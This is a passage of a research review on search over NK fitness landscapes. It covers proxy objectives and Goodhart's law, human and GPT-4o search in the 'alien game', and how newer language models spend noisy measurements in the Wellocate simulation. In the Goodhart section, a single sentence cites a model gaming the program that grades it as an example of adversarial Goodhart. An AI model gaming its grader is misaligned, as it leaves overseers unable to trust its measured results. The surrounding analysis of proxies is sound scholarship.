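Research on multi-objective optimisation, where a solver looks for good compromises among several scores, supplies such landscapes. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, give all the objectives the same N, K and partners. They draw the corresponding table entries together, with a chosen correlation. To keep the entries uniform, they draw pairs of correlated normal numbers and convert each number to its percentile. (For a target correlation of 0.5, the normal numbers need a correlation of about 0.52.)

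Entries at different positions are unrelated, so two objectives vary together only through their corresponding entries. The average correlation between the objectives therefore equals the correlation between those entries. Verel and colleagues confirmed this by scoring every string on 30 landscapes per setting, all with N=18. The method is still used, for example in *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026).

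These landscapes also show how common the freeze is. One string dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A Pareto local optimum is a string that no neighbour dominates. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues counted these strings in *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012). They also ran a climber that moves only to dominating neighbours, which is almost the same rule as Ethiraj and Levinthal's.

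With two objectives, N=18 and K=4, a landscape had an average of 672 Pareto local optima among its 262,144 strings when the correlation between the objectives was 0.9. At a correlation of −0.9, the average was 82,093, so the climber would stop at nearly a third of all strings. Raising K had a smaller effect. At a correlation of 0.9, the average rose from 192 at K=2 to 6,048 at K=10. With five objectives and negative correlations, almost every string was a Pareto local optimum.

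Verel and colleagues designed these landscapes for problems in which every objective counts. An experimenter can turn a two-objective landscape into a proxy experiment by showing the searcher only one objective and judging the result by the other, F.

### A proxy that never makes harder search backfire on average

A simple way to make a proxy is to mix the true landscape with an unrelated one:

P = rF + √(1 − r²) E

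E is a second NK landscape with the same N, K and partners as F but its own random tables. The number r sets the correlation between the proxy and the true objective, from 0, where the proxy gives no information about the true objective, to 1, where it ranks solutions exactly as the true objective does.

The mathematics is simplest if the table entries come from a standard normal distribution and the score is their sum divided by √N. Every string's score in F, E and P then has mean 0 and variance 1 over the random draws. P is also an ordinary NK landscape with the same K, so changing r changes how good the proxy is but not how hard it is to search.

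Suppose a searcher sees only P and picks a string by any method at all. To find the true value it should expect, take one entry c from F's tables and the corresponding entry p from P's. Their covariance is r. Now subtract from c the part that p predicts, leaving q = c − rp. The covariance of q with p is r − r = 0, and for jointly normal numbers zero covariance means independence. The same holds for every entry, so the leftovers form a landscape Q = F − rP that is independent of P. The searcher's choice carries no information about Q, whose average at the chosen string is therefore zero. Hence:

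expected F(found) = r × P(found)

This holds for greedy climbing, random sampling and exhaustive search. As long as r is positive, even if it is small, a string with a higher proxy score has a higher expected true value, so searching harder raises the true value on average.

The two losses follow directly. Let B be the expected score of the best string, which is the same for F and P because their tables have the same distribution. The expected proxy loss is (1−r)B. The expected search loss is r times the difference between B and the searcher's average proxy score. On a landscape with N=10 and K=9, B is about 3.25, and a typical peak scores about 1.59. For a searcher that stops on a typical peak of the proxy, this gives:

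| r | True value at the proxy's best | True value at a typical proxy peak | Proxy loss | Search loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 1.59 | 0 | 1.66 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 1.43 | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 | 0 |

The loss from the bad proxy equals the loss from getting stuck at r of about 0.66. Below that, the loss from the proxy is larger, and differences between good and poor searchers become hard to see in F, though they remain fully visible in P.

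The same relation explains a pattern in the many-goals table. With eight goals, pursuing one of them raises the mean by 0.021, and pursuing the mean directly raises it by 0.058. The ratio is 0.36, close to the correlation of 0.35. Both searchers climb about equally far on the score they see, but the one with the proxy keeps only a fraction r of the gain. (The match isn't exact because those tables are uniform, not normal.)

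Individual runs can differ a good deal from the average. At r=0.5, the leftover landscape Q has a standard deviation of 0.87, about as large as the expected search loss. In roughly a quarter of runs, the typical proxy peak would be better on the true objective than the proxy's best string, as in the swapped three-choice example. A test on only a few landscapes could therefore easily make getting stuck look useful, even though this kind of proxy gives no such benefit over many landscapes.

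The exact result requires F and E to have the same K and partners. Suppose instead that F is smooth (K=0), E is completely rugged (K=9), N is 10 and r is 0.7. The correlation between neighbouring proxy scores is 0.44, about the same as in an ordinary NK landscape with K between 4 and 5. The searcher sees a rugged landscape, although the true one has a single peak. It could do better by averaging the scores of neighbouring strings, which would cancel some of the error. In this setup, a weaker proxy would also be harder to search, so an experimenter couldn't easily separate the effect of the proxy's weakness from the effect of its ruggedness.

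### Proxies that do make harder search backfire

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, looks for a model in which optimising a proxy close to the real goal gives worse results than not optimising at all. The post notes that such a model is surprisingly hard to build. Adding unrelated noise to the goal doesn't produce one, because the highest proxy scores still tend to go with high true values.

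The post's example is the story of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes, although the value of its output also depends on the nails' size and strength. If the factory starts with a random mould, the nails are as likely to be too big as too small, so a change that increases the number may well improve the size too. But real factories don't start at random. People quickly adopt any change that improves one measure and harms none. Once those changes run out, the factory is at a Pareto optimum, where improving any measure harms another, so making more nails means making worse ones. Even then, pushing for more nails may help for a while if the factory has been making too few, but it does harm once the factory passes the best compromise.

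In the simple organisation with two goals, the effect of pursuing one goal alone depends on the starting point. The search ends at the same string wherever it starts, and the mean of the two goals there averages 0.583. This is an improvement for an organisation that starts at random, with a mean of 0.500. An organisation that has first made every change that helps both goals already averages 0.583, so on average it gains nothing. One that has already found the best compromise averages 0.617, and pursuing a single goal makes it worse.

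In a geometric example from the discussion under the post, pursuing the proxy first raises the quantity of interest and then lowers it. Suppose the goal is to maximise x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the point must stay inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0.6, the searcher can raise x to 0.8 before reaching the edge, which increases the total from 0.6 to 1.4. After that it can raise x only by lowering y, and when x reaches 1, y is 0 and the total has fallen to 1. Raising x increases the total everywhere inside the circle, but maximising x always leads to the edge, where the proxy and the goal can conflict.

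Scott Garrabrant, whose question prompted the post, distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect. In the regressional type, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high error, so the true value is lower than the proxy suggests, but the option with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected true value. The mixed landscape P = rF + √(1 − r²)E is a pure case of this. In the extremal type, very high proxy scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the ordinary relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, height helps basketball players, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. The circle is also an extremal case.

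The causal type arises when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a basketball team puts its players in high heels to make them taller. In the adversarial type, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as when a model games the program that grades it. Neither type fits an ordinary NK landscape well, because the searcher can only choose a string, each string has fixed values of P and F, and nobody can manipulate the tables. An NK test of whether harder search can backfire therefore has to include the extremal type by design.

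Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy harder starts to reduce the true reward in small decision problems such as grid worlds and branching trees. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and made a series of proxies by gradually blending in the other. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward began to fall at some point.

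Their explanation extends the circle example to more dimensions. They represent each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which the reward rises fastest. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy from inside the solid improves both rewards at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the direction along the face that most increases the proxy may lower the true reward. Each new face adds another chance of this, so more optimisation makes a downturn more likely.

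Those blended proxies resemble the mixed landscape, which never causes a downturn on average. This is compatible with the 19.3% figure, which counts individual experiments with any fall at all, because the average can keep improving while some experiments get worse.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the downturn, which amounts to deliberately getting stuck. They report that the effect was less severe for myopic agents, which give little weight to later rewards. A short planning horizon may therefore look like an advantage if agents optimizing a bad proxy are judged only by the true objective.

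The amount of search needed to reach the downturn depends on the proxy. OpenAI, in work on models such as GPT-3, used a model trained to predict human preferences as a proxy for what people want. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically optimise the proxy about as hard as picking the best of 60,000 sampled answers would before the true objective began to fall. For comparison, an NK landscape with N=16 has 65,536 strings. On a much smaller landscape, even a perfect search might apply too little optimisation pressure to reach the downturn with a proxy of that quality.

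An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing where the downturn occurs. One way is to start with the mixed landscape at r=0.5 and, wherever P exceeds 2, subtract the excess from F. The expected true value then rises with the proxy score, reaches 1.0 at P=2, and falls after that. With N=10 and K=9, a searcher stuck at a proxy score of 1.59 can expect a true value of about 0.8, while one that finds the proxy's best string, at about 3.25, can expect less than 0.4. The true objective is no longer strictly an NK landscape, but the searcher sees only P, which is still an NK landscape.

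### Simplified and noisy evaluation

A proxy can also help if the searcher later sees the true scores. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, gave simulated agents a mental model with fewer dimensions than the NK-style landscape they were searching. These crude models still guided the early search well and usefully restricted the trial and error that followed. Switching to a different mental model also helped agents adapt by drawing their attention to other parts of the problem, but they could lose what they had learned under the old one.

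The three-choice landscape, with its original true scores, shows how this can work. Suppose the mental model contains only the first position and rates each setting by the average score of all strings that have it. Strings that begin with 0 average 0.45, and strings that begin with 1 average 0.55. A searcher that follows this model fixes the first position at 1 and then improves the other two by their true scores. From any of the four strings that begin with 1, it reaches 111. Without the model, the best-neighbour rule ends on the lower peak, 000, half the time. The model keeps the searcher away from the slope that leads to 000, although it doesn't identify 111 as the best string.

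*Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen et al., 2025) uses a different simplification. Its agents compare themselves with their peers, using an upper reference point for the performance they aspire to and a lower one for survival. They then move over a "terraced" version of the real landscape. Strings on the same terrace look alike even when their true scores differ, so a searcher could cross a shallow valley without registering a loss, but could also miss a real improvement.

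In other simulations the searcher has the right objective but misjudges how well options meet it. Knudsen and Levinthal (2007), in *Two Faces of Search*, argue that formal models of organisations assumed people have to discover their options, but largely neglected that people also evaluate those options imperfectly. Hovhannisian (2004), in *“Imperfect” Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes*, considers the usual hill-climbing model inconsistent because its searcher can't see beyond the next step, yet knows exactly how good an untried technology will be. In Hovhannisian's simulations, following the uphill rule less precisely improved results, up to a point.

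Errors can help a searcher by making it leave a low peak, as in the simulations by Marengo and colleagues. But the error must be new at each reading, like the noise in the readings that Karim and Keon gave to language models. A fixed proxy has the same error every time, so it moves the peaks and may add new ones, but it never makes the searcher leave a peak it has reached.

A consistent bias can also keep a searcher moving. *Evaluating the New* (Baumann and Martignoni, 2011) simulated firms that systematically overrate or underrate any option they haven't adopted yet. A firm that slightly overrates new options will accept a small loss, mistaking it for a gain. After it moves, its old position counts as a new option and gets the same bonus, so no fixed proxy landscape could produce this behaviour. A slight bias towards the new raised long-run performance when decisions were highly interdependent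 and the environment was stable. A stronger bias reduced performance substantially, and accurate evaluation was best under most other conditions. In the unstable environments, the landscape changed every ten periods, with each table entry keeping only a fifth of its old value and taking the rest from a new random draw.

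## Experiments with people and language models on NK landscapes

The simulated searchers described so far follow rules that researchers wrote, but the people and language models in these experiments searched without a prescribed rule. People made larger changes than greedy local search would. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, made smaller changes than people did on the same landscapes. In a 2026 experiment with noisy scores, five newer models all ended with worse strings than a simple scripted rule did, mostly because they hadn't found enough good candidates to choose from. None of these experiments used a fixed proxy objective, and only the GPT-4o experiment varied K for a language model that did the searching itself.

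### The alien game

In the alien game, participants imagine that they have met an unknown species and sell it pictures. A picture is a combination of ten symbols, each switched on or off, and an NK landscape with N=10 determines how much the alien pays for it. Participants don't know the alien's taste in advance, and the symbols have no familiar meaning, so they can learn only from the payoffs of the combinations they try.

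*Search on Rugged Landscapes* (Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher, 2014) found that participants tried combinations close to their current one after an improvement, and gradually made larger changes after failures. K affected their search only indirectly, by changing how often a trial succeeded. At K=0, half of all single changes to a random string are improvements. At K=9, the scores are independent, so the tenth string a player tries has only a one in ten chance of being the best so far. A player on a rugged landscape therefore fails more often and so searches more widely, even without noticing that the landscape is rugged.

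Participants also explored too much, because they gave up on local improvements too early. This is easy to do with ten symbols. If two of a string's ten neighbours are better than it, a player who tries three single changes at random and then gives up has a 47% chance of missing both. On other search tasks, language models more often explore too little.

The goal in the 2014 experiment was to find the best picture. Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, instead asked 69 people to earn as much as possible in total over 24 trials. Each person played three times, with K at 0, 5 and 9. Players could stop searching at any point and sell the best picture they had found so far in every remaining trial.

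Whether people kept searching and how far they searched depended on different feedback. People who got good payoffs in the first few trials kept experimenting for longer. More recent payoffs influenced how large their changes were, especially late in the game. Billinger and colleagues conclude that predictions about search can be wrong if they don't treat the two decisions separately. Measurements of an agent also need to separate them. A player who sells the best picture again has a search distance of 0, so an average over all trials would make early stopping look like very local search.

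### GPT-4o in the alien game

Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, gave the 2021 game to GPT-4o. They used the original landscapes and kept the instructions as close as they could to the ones people had received. They replaced the symbols with the names of Greek letters and kept the whole history of trials and payoffs in the model's context. GPT-4o also took an adapted version of the multiple-choice test on the rules. They ran the game 69 times at each K, with one landscape per run.

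Among players who were still searching, the mean search distance was 1.31 for GPT-4o and 2.36 for people. Much of the difference came at the beginning and end of the game. People changed about four symbols in their first search, and GPT-4o changed about two. Both then made smaller changes, which were closer in size, before making larger ones again in the last trials.

GPT-4o's runs also varied less than people's did. Albert and Billinger tried to correct this by adding 14 runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, to the 69 GPT-4o runs. The mixture had a mean search distance of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 1.93, close to the 2.37 and 1.97 for people. But to raise the mean that much, the 14 GPT-3.5 runs must have changed roughly five to seven symbols at a time, depending on how long they kept searching. A random string differs from any given string in five of its ten symbols on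 average. The mixture therefore combined narrow searchers with more or less random ones, so its similarity to the human results is weak evidence that either model searched as people do.

About 20% of both people and GPT-4o runs were still searching in trial 24. GPT-4o's stopping depended more on K than people's did, and at K=9 GPT-4o stopped somewhat earlier than people. Its stopping also depended on the prompt. Each trial's prompt began with an instruction to consider what the model knew so far. Without that instruction, some runs returned a new combination but no reasoning, and these runs often never stopped searching. The results were similar when Albert and Billinger described the task as finding food for a newly discovered animal or as choosing zeros and ones.

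### Forward-looking statements and stopping

Albert and Billinger also asked GPT-4o to think aloud in another 900 runs, 300 at each K. A separate language model sorted GPT-4o's statements into backward-looking ones, about earlier trials and their lessons, and forward-looking ones, about next steps and general strategy. They measured attention by dividing the number of characters in the forward-looking text by the number in the backward-looking text.

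They report that more forward-looking runs made larger changes but were also more likely to stop searching, and that the link with stopping weakened towards the end of the game. Their explanation is that thinking ahead includes planning to exploit a good picture. However, the printed regression shows the opposite pattern for stopping. Its outcome is labelled "active search", and the coefficient for forward-looking text is positive (0.011), which would mean more searching. The interaction with trial number has a coefficient of −0.001, so forward-looking text would start to predict stopping at around trial 11, though rounding makes that point uncertain. The coefficient for K=9 in the same column is negative, which fits the finding that GPT-4o stopped earlier at K=9, so the label is probably right and the description in the text wrong.

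The link would be hard to interpret even if its sign were settled. A sentence such as "I will keep selling this picture" counts as a forward-looking statement, so part of the link with stopping comes from how the measure counts text. How much a model writes about the future is also different from how many steps ahead it plans, and 24 trials may be too few to reveal how far ahead it plans.

The regression supports one comparison with people. GPT-4o made smaller changes when its best payoff so far was higher, which is consistent with success narrowing search. But for a given best payoff, it made larger changes when the last trial's payoff was higher.

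### Whether GPT-4o's narrow search was a mistake

Albert and Billinger don't report the best or total payoffs that GPT-4o reached, so the study doesn't show whether it played better or worse than people. The shorter search distance doesn't show this either, because how much it reduces payoffs depends on K.

At K=0, changing one symbol at a time works very well. A player who changes each symbol once and keeps the improvements has the best picture after ten changes, with about half of the game left to sell it. At K=9, the number of symbols changed makes no difference, because every untried string has the same expected score. Of the three settings, only K=5 involves a tradeoff. If the best string so far scores 0.65, a string one change away scores 0.56 on average, and a string two changes away scores 0.52. Small changes therefore lose less income during the search, but a player who makes only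 small changes may miss a higher peak elsewhere.

Stopping early can also be a good strategy. At K=9, scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.091, and each new string is an independent draw. Suppose a player has 23 trials left and a best score of 0.61. Trying a new string instead of reusing the best one lowers the expected score on that trial by 0.11. The new string has an 11% chance of being better, and the expected improvement over the following 22 trials also totals about 0.11. So a player who knows how the scores are distributed should stop searching at this point with any score above 0.61, even though the best string on such a landscape averages 0.78.

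The threshold falls as the game goes on. About half of the players who followed this rule would stop within the first five trials, and about four-fifths within the first ten. GPT-4o's earlier stopping at K=9 may therefore have been closer to ideal play than people's. The fifth of players who were still searching in trial 24 had little reason to continue, since a new picture in the last trial earns only that trial's payoff. To test whether an agent gets stuck, an experimenter should reward the best string found, as the 2014 experiment did, and not the sum of all payoffs. Albert and Billinger also ran that version and found a similar resemblance between GPT-4o and people.

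This experiment also tested the effect of K with only one landscape at each K. All 69 runs at a given K searched that landscape, so averaging them evens out the model's randomness but not the landscape's peculiarities.

GPT-4o is an old model, so the result may not carry over to newer ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), which tests groups of language-model agents on a spatial search task, warns that behaviour in such experiments differs substantially between model generations.

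### Searching with noisy measurements

Karim and Keon tested more recent models in Wellocate, their simulation of a laboratory campaign. The landscape has four positions, twenty letters and K=1. An agent has 15 rounds of four measurements, 60 in all, and then nominates one string, which they score by its true value. They rescaled the landscape so that the best string has a value of 8.76. Every campaign starts from the same string, which has a value of 6.87.

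The simulation also copies some of the difficulties of testing real proteins. Only the top 7% of strings count as viable. The environment rejects orders for any other string, and the agent has to choose a replacement. If three replacements in a row are also rejected, the agent loses that measurement. About 15% of the remaining orders fail at random. Readings are noisy, so the agent has to decide how many measurements to use on new strings and how many on repeating old ones. Sixty readings are far too few to work out the whole landscape, whose four tables contain 1,600 entries.

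Karim and Keon compared the models with three scripted rules. The guessing rule repeats its current best string once a round and otherwise tries untested one-letter changes to it. The model-guided rule estimates how good each letter is at each position from the average reading of the strings that have it there, then tries the strings with the highest total. It also repeats one leading string each round and spends the last three rounds on its four best. The informed rule works like the guessing rule but has a list of the viable strings, which the models lack.

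They divide an agent's shortfall into two parts. The exploration loss is the true value of the best string on the landscape minus that of the best string the agent measured. The selection loss is the true value of the best string it measured minus that of the string it nominated.

| Searcher | Share of measurements spent on repeats | True value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
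| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The model-guided rule reached 7.93 and the informed rule 8.00. The models' improvement over the starting string was between 75% and 89% of the guessing rule's.

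The five final picks have similar true values, although the models searched in very different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated almost every measurement and chose almost perfectly among the few strings it had tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but often picked a string with one lucky reading. Recording only the true value of the final pick would have hidden this difference.

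The models with high repeat shares stopped climbing, but not necessarily on a local peak. In an earlier set of runs with the same prompt, the average number of different strings measured per campaign was 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.9 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 11.3 for Opus 4.7, compared with 28.9 for the guessing rule. The starting string alone has 24 viable neighbours, so a searcher that has measured three strings can't know whether it is on a peak. Karim and Keon don't report whether the final picks were peaks. The reasons the models gave suggest that they started with local search, changing one letter of their best string at a time, and after a few steps switched to confirming the results they had.

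### Why the models repeated measurements

The models repeated measurements too often even without noise, so they were not doing it only to deal with noise. When Karim and Keon removed the noise without telling the models, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 still repeated strings in roughly half to nearly all of their measurements. In a separate one-round test, the prompt said that readings were exact and every possible string was valid. Repeats could therefore give no new information, but they still made up 24% of Opus 4.7's choices, 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 56% of DeepSeek V3.1's. Noise raised these shares considerably, so the models did respond to it.

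The models may also have repeated some strings to avoid rejections, since a string that has worked before is safe to order again, but this doesn't explain most of the repeats. When Karim and Keon removed the penalty for rejections and said so in the prompt, the same three models still used at least 75% of their measurements on repeats.

They then gave these models three kinds of help. A running summary of all readings and a description of how the landscape works each changed the repeat share by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried strings reduced the share by 18 points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. Karim and Keon conclude that these models run out of new strings worth trying.

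This is plausible, but the list also did part of the search for the agent. Every string on it was one letter away from one of the agent's three best, and a simple statistical model fitted to the agent's own readings had ranked them. A list of random untried neighbours would show whether the language models lacked ideas or a way to choose between them.

On this landscape the list hardly improved the final picks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the true value of the best measured string by 0.17 but also raised the selection loss by 0.13. For DeepSeek V3.1, the increases were 0.08 and 0.10. The models found better strings but were worse at picking the best one, because they had fewer readings of each.

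Turning on reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash normally ran without it. With it on, they spent 7 to 12 points less of their budget on repeats and measured four to seven more strings per campaign. But their final picks got worse by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the best strings they found were worse, so the extra strings were evidently poorly chosen.

In 78% of its campaigns, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro nominated a string it had measured only once. To test whether more checking would have helped, Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns and used the last round to measure its three leading strings again. This improved the final pick by 0.09, about a quarter of the selection loss. They suggest that an agent needs to confirm its results throughout the campaign.

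Results from a small neural network trained in Wellocate cast some doubt on that advice. On the same campaigns as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the network spent about 10% of its measurements on repeats, and in general most of its repeats were retries of failed orders. Its final picks still averaged 7.87, against 7.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A searcher can therefore get good results with few repeats if it chooses its new strings well, and the scripted rules' repeat shares of 24% to 38% are a point of comparison rather than the correct amount.

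### A noisy reading as a mild proxy

The models in Wellocate receive readings, but Karim and Keon judge the models by true values, so a reading is a proxy for the true value. Suppose ten strings all have a true value of 7.5 and each is read once. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.55, the highest of the ten averages 8.34, which is 0.84 above the true value. If an agent nominates the string with the best average reading, its selection loss is the proxy loss among the strings it has measured.

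This proxy is mild because, unlike a fixed one, it becomes more accurate when the searcher repeats a trial. If the candidates' true values have the same variance as the noise, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.71 for single readings, 0.82 for averages of two and 0.89 for averages of four.

The Goodhart effect here is also only regressional, so among strings with one reading each, the one with the highest reading is still the best choice. The experiment therefore tests whether models guard against being misled by lucky readings, but not how they would behave if raising the proxy eventually lowered the true value.

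Repeating a reading is worthwhile only if noise could change the choice. On the generated landscape, the ten best strings are all within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the best one, so single readings often put them in the wrong order. With the noise at its normal level, the guessing rule did best with one repeat reading per round.

### Two real protein landscapes

Karim and Keon also used published measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, as landscapes. Each dataset covers nearly all combinations of the twenty amino acids at four positions. These aren't NK landscapes, because the epistasis comes from the proteins themselves and experimenters can't vary K. Testing on them shows whether behaviour on the generated landscape carries over to real data.

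A model may remember the answer from published data. When Opus 4.7 saw GB1 with the real amino-acid letters, it named the best measured variant in the first round of 11 out of 20 campaigns. Four random viable guesses would include that variant 0.035% of the time. In the main experiment, Karim and Keon therefore replaced the letters at each position with arbitrary ones, which kept the shape of the landscape but made memory useless. Opus 4.7's final pick on GB1 averaged 4.78 with the new letters and 7.59 with the real ones.

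| Searcher | Repeats, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 | Repeats, PhoQ | Final pick, PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.3% | 4.78 | 62.8% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 1.12 | 63.7% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.0% | 0.84 | 89.9% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.4% | 6.36 | 23.9% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 4.90 | 14.7% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 0.9% | 6.09 | 1.0% | 2.05 |
| Informed rule | 0.0% | 6.02 | 0.0% | 2.63 |
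| Model-guided rule | 22.6% | 5.61 | 25.3% | 1.89 |

The best value is again 8.76 on both landscapes. The ten best strings differ in value from the best by 2.95 standard deviations of the noise on GB1 and 6.80 on PhoQ, much more than on the generated landscape, so the guessing rule did best without planned repeats. Models that kept repeating measurements did much worse as a result on GB1, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of 3.9 and 2.4 different strings. The list of untried strings raised the value of their final picks on GB1 by more than three units. Supplying candidates helps most where the difference between good and mediocre strings is large.

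GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, was the only one with a higher average than the guessing rule on GB1, and it had the highest average of the five on PhoQ. Its lead over the guessing rule is uncertain on both because it often nominated the same string. It chose one string, worth 6.28, in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns, and another in 14 of its PhoQ campaigns. If the campaigns that share a string count as one piece of evidence, the possible range for its lead includes zero.

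The repeated nominations could also be a sign of local search, since all campaigns begin at the same string and a searcher that climbs in small steps from a fixed start tends to end on the same few peaks. The string GPT-6.1 Sol nominated most often on GB1 scored well below the maximum, which would fit a local optimum. Checking the published values of its 76 neighbours would show whether it is one, but Karim and Keon don't report doing this.

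### How far the Wellocate results reach

Karim and Keon gave the guessing rule an advantage over the models by choosing its number of repeats per round after the runs, to give the best average pick on each landscape. With no repeats, the rule reached 7.71 on the generated landscape, about level with the models and below DeepSeek V3.1's 7.76. The model-guided rule is a fairer comparison, but it was added to the study later. It also came ahead of all five models, and it performed almost as well with one repeat per round as at its best setting.

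The models also worked without tools, three of them with reasoning off and two at the lowest reasoning setting. An agent that could run code could fit the same simple statistical model that the model-guided rule uses, which would probably change the results a great deal. The main comparison used only one generated landscape and one starting string, so the repeated campaigns differed only in their noise and failures.

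Most importantly for the question of local optima, the language models searched only at K=1, where the interactions are weak. Karim and Keon chose this so that poor results would reflect how a model uses its measurements rather than the difficulty of the search. They also ran the scripted rules and the trained network at K=2 and K=3, though the network had trained only at K=1.

| K | Correlation between neighbouring scores | Trained network's lead over random ordering |
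|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The lead shrinks almost in step with the correlation, as theory predicts for a searcher that builds new strings from its best ones. At K=3, with four positions, a string's fitness gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours, and the remaining lead of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero. A language model that does no better than random choice at K=3 is therefore not necessarily searching badly. To test how agents cope with increasing ruggedness, an experiment needs more positions, so that K can rise without removing all the structure.

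No published experiment appears to have tested how a current language model searches an NK landscape. Two NK studies from 2026 use simulated agents instead. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses NK landscapes to represent the choices of research teams that adopt AI. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds choices that never change the score, to represent the many scientific hypotheses that lead nowhere. Both help explain what a given search rule would do, but neither measures how a language model searches.

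### A search controller written by a language model

A language model can also write the search rule for an ordinary program to run. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* tests this on landscapes with N=50 and K=2. The program keeps one string, flips a chosen number of random positions at each step, and accepts the new string if it scores at least as high. Choosing how many positions to flip is difficult because large random changes help early in a search but rarely near a peak.

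Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, received a table summarising 300 earlier searches. The table gave the probability of an improvement and the average gain for each combination of score range and number of flips. The model used it to write a short Python program that predicts the effect of each possible number of flips. The search uses the number with the best prediction at every step. The program predicts only one step ahead, which can be enough to leave a peak because a single step can flip several positions.

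In the part of the table printed in the study, flipping one position improves a string scoring between 34 and 36 only 0.2% of the time, while flipping two does so 3.3% of the time. (Scores here are sums over 50 positions, so 35 corresponds to 0.70 on the usual scale.) Many of these strings must be at or near local peaks with an escape depth of 2. The program the model wrote also has a rule for getting unstuck. In the simplified version shown in the study, the program is limited to flips of 5, 10 or 25 positions after 100 steps without progress.

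With 10,000 steps per search, the controller reached an average score of 36.94 on fifteen landscapes. Always flipping five positions gave 36.32, and choosing the number at random gave 36.31. Always flipping one position, which is greedy local search, gave 35.21. A greedy search of that length has almost certainly tried every neighbour of its final string, so it scored 1.73 lower than the controller mainly because it stayed on a local peak. The controller scored highest on all fifteen landscapes, although the data used to build it came from only one of them.

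The same program, unchanged, also came first at K=3 and K=4. Its lead over flipping five positions grew from 0.62 at K=2 to 0.72 at K=3 and 0.85 at K=4. It scored 37.42 at K=4, higher than at K=2, as expected, since peak heights rise with K when K is small. The study doesn't report the best possible scores, so it isn't clear how much room for improvement remained.

Much of the controller's success came from the table. With only a verbal description of the problem, it did worse than the simple rules, and its ranking of the possible numbers of flips was slightly worse than random. With the table, it mostly had to write a program that looks up the figures. The study doesn't report how a hand-written program using the same table would do on NK landscapes, which would be the natural comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 also never chose a string itself, so its success doesn't show that it would avoid local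 peaks if it searched directly. The result suggests that an agent able to write and run code could do better by building a search program than by proposing strings one at a time.

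## Experiments with language models on other adjustable search tasks

Language models also search poorly on several other tasks whose difficulty an experimenter can adjust. In the study most relevant to local optima, rules a few lines long found better solutions than GPT-5 on three tasks with built-in traps. But not every failure involves a local optimum. Some models commit to an option after very little evidence, and some explore too much.

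### Three tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* gives a model a fixed number of queries and scores the best solution it finds as a fraction of the best possible. The query results contain no noise, and in each task an easily found solution can draw the searcher away from a much better one.

In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The curve in the main test has seven broad decoy hills, at most 5 high, and one narrow peak with a height of 20. The narrow peak rises above the decoys over only a few per cent of the interval, so a searcher can easily miss it and climb a decoy instead. The top of the tallest decoy scores about 0.24. (That is 5 out of 21, because the narrow peak happens to stand on one of the lower decoys.)

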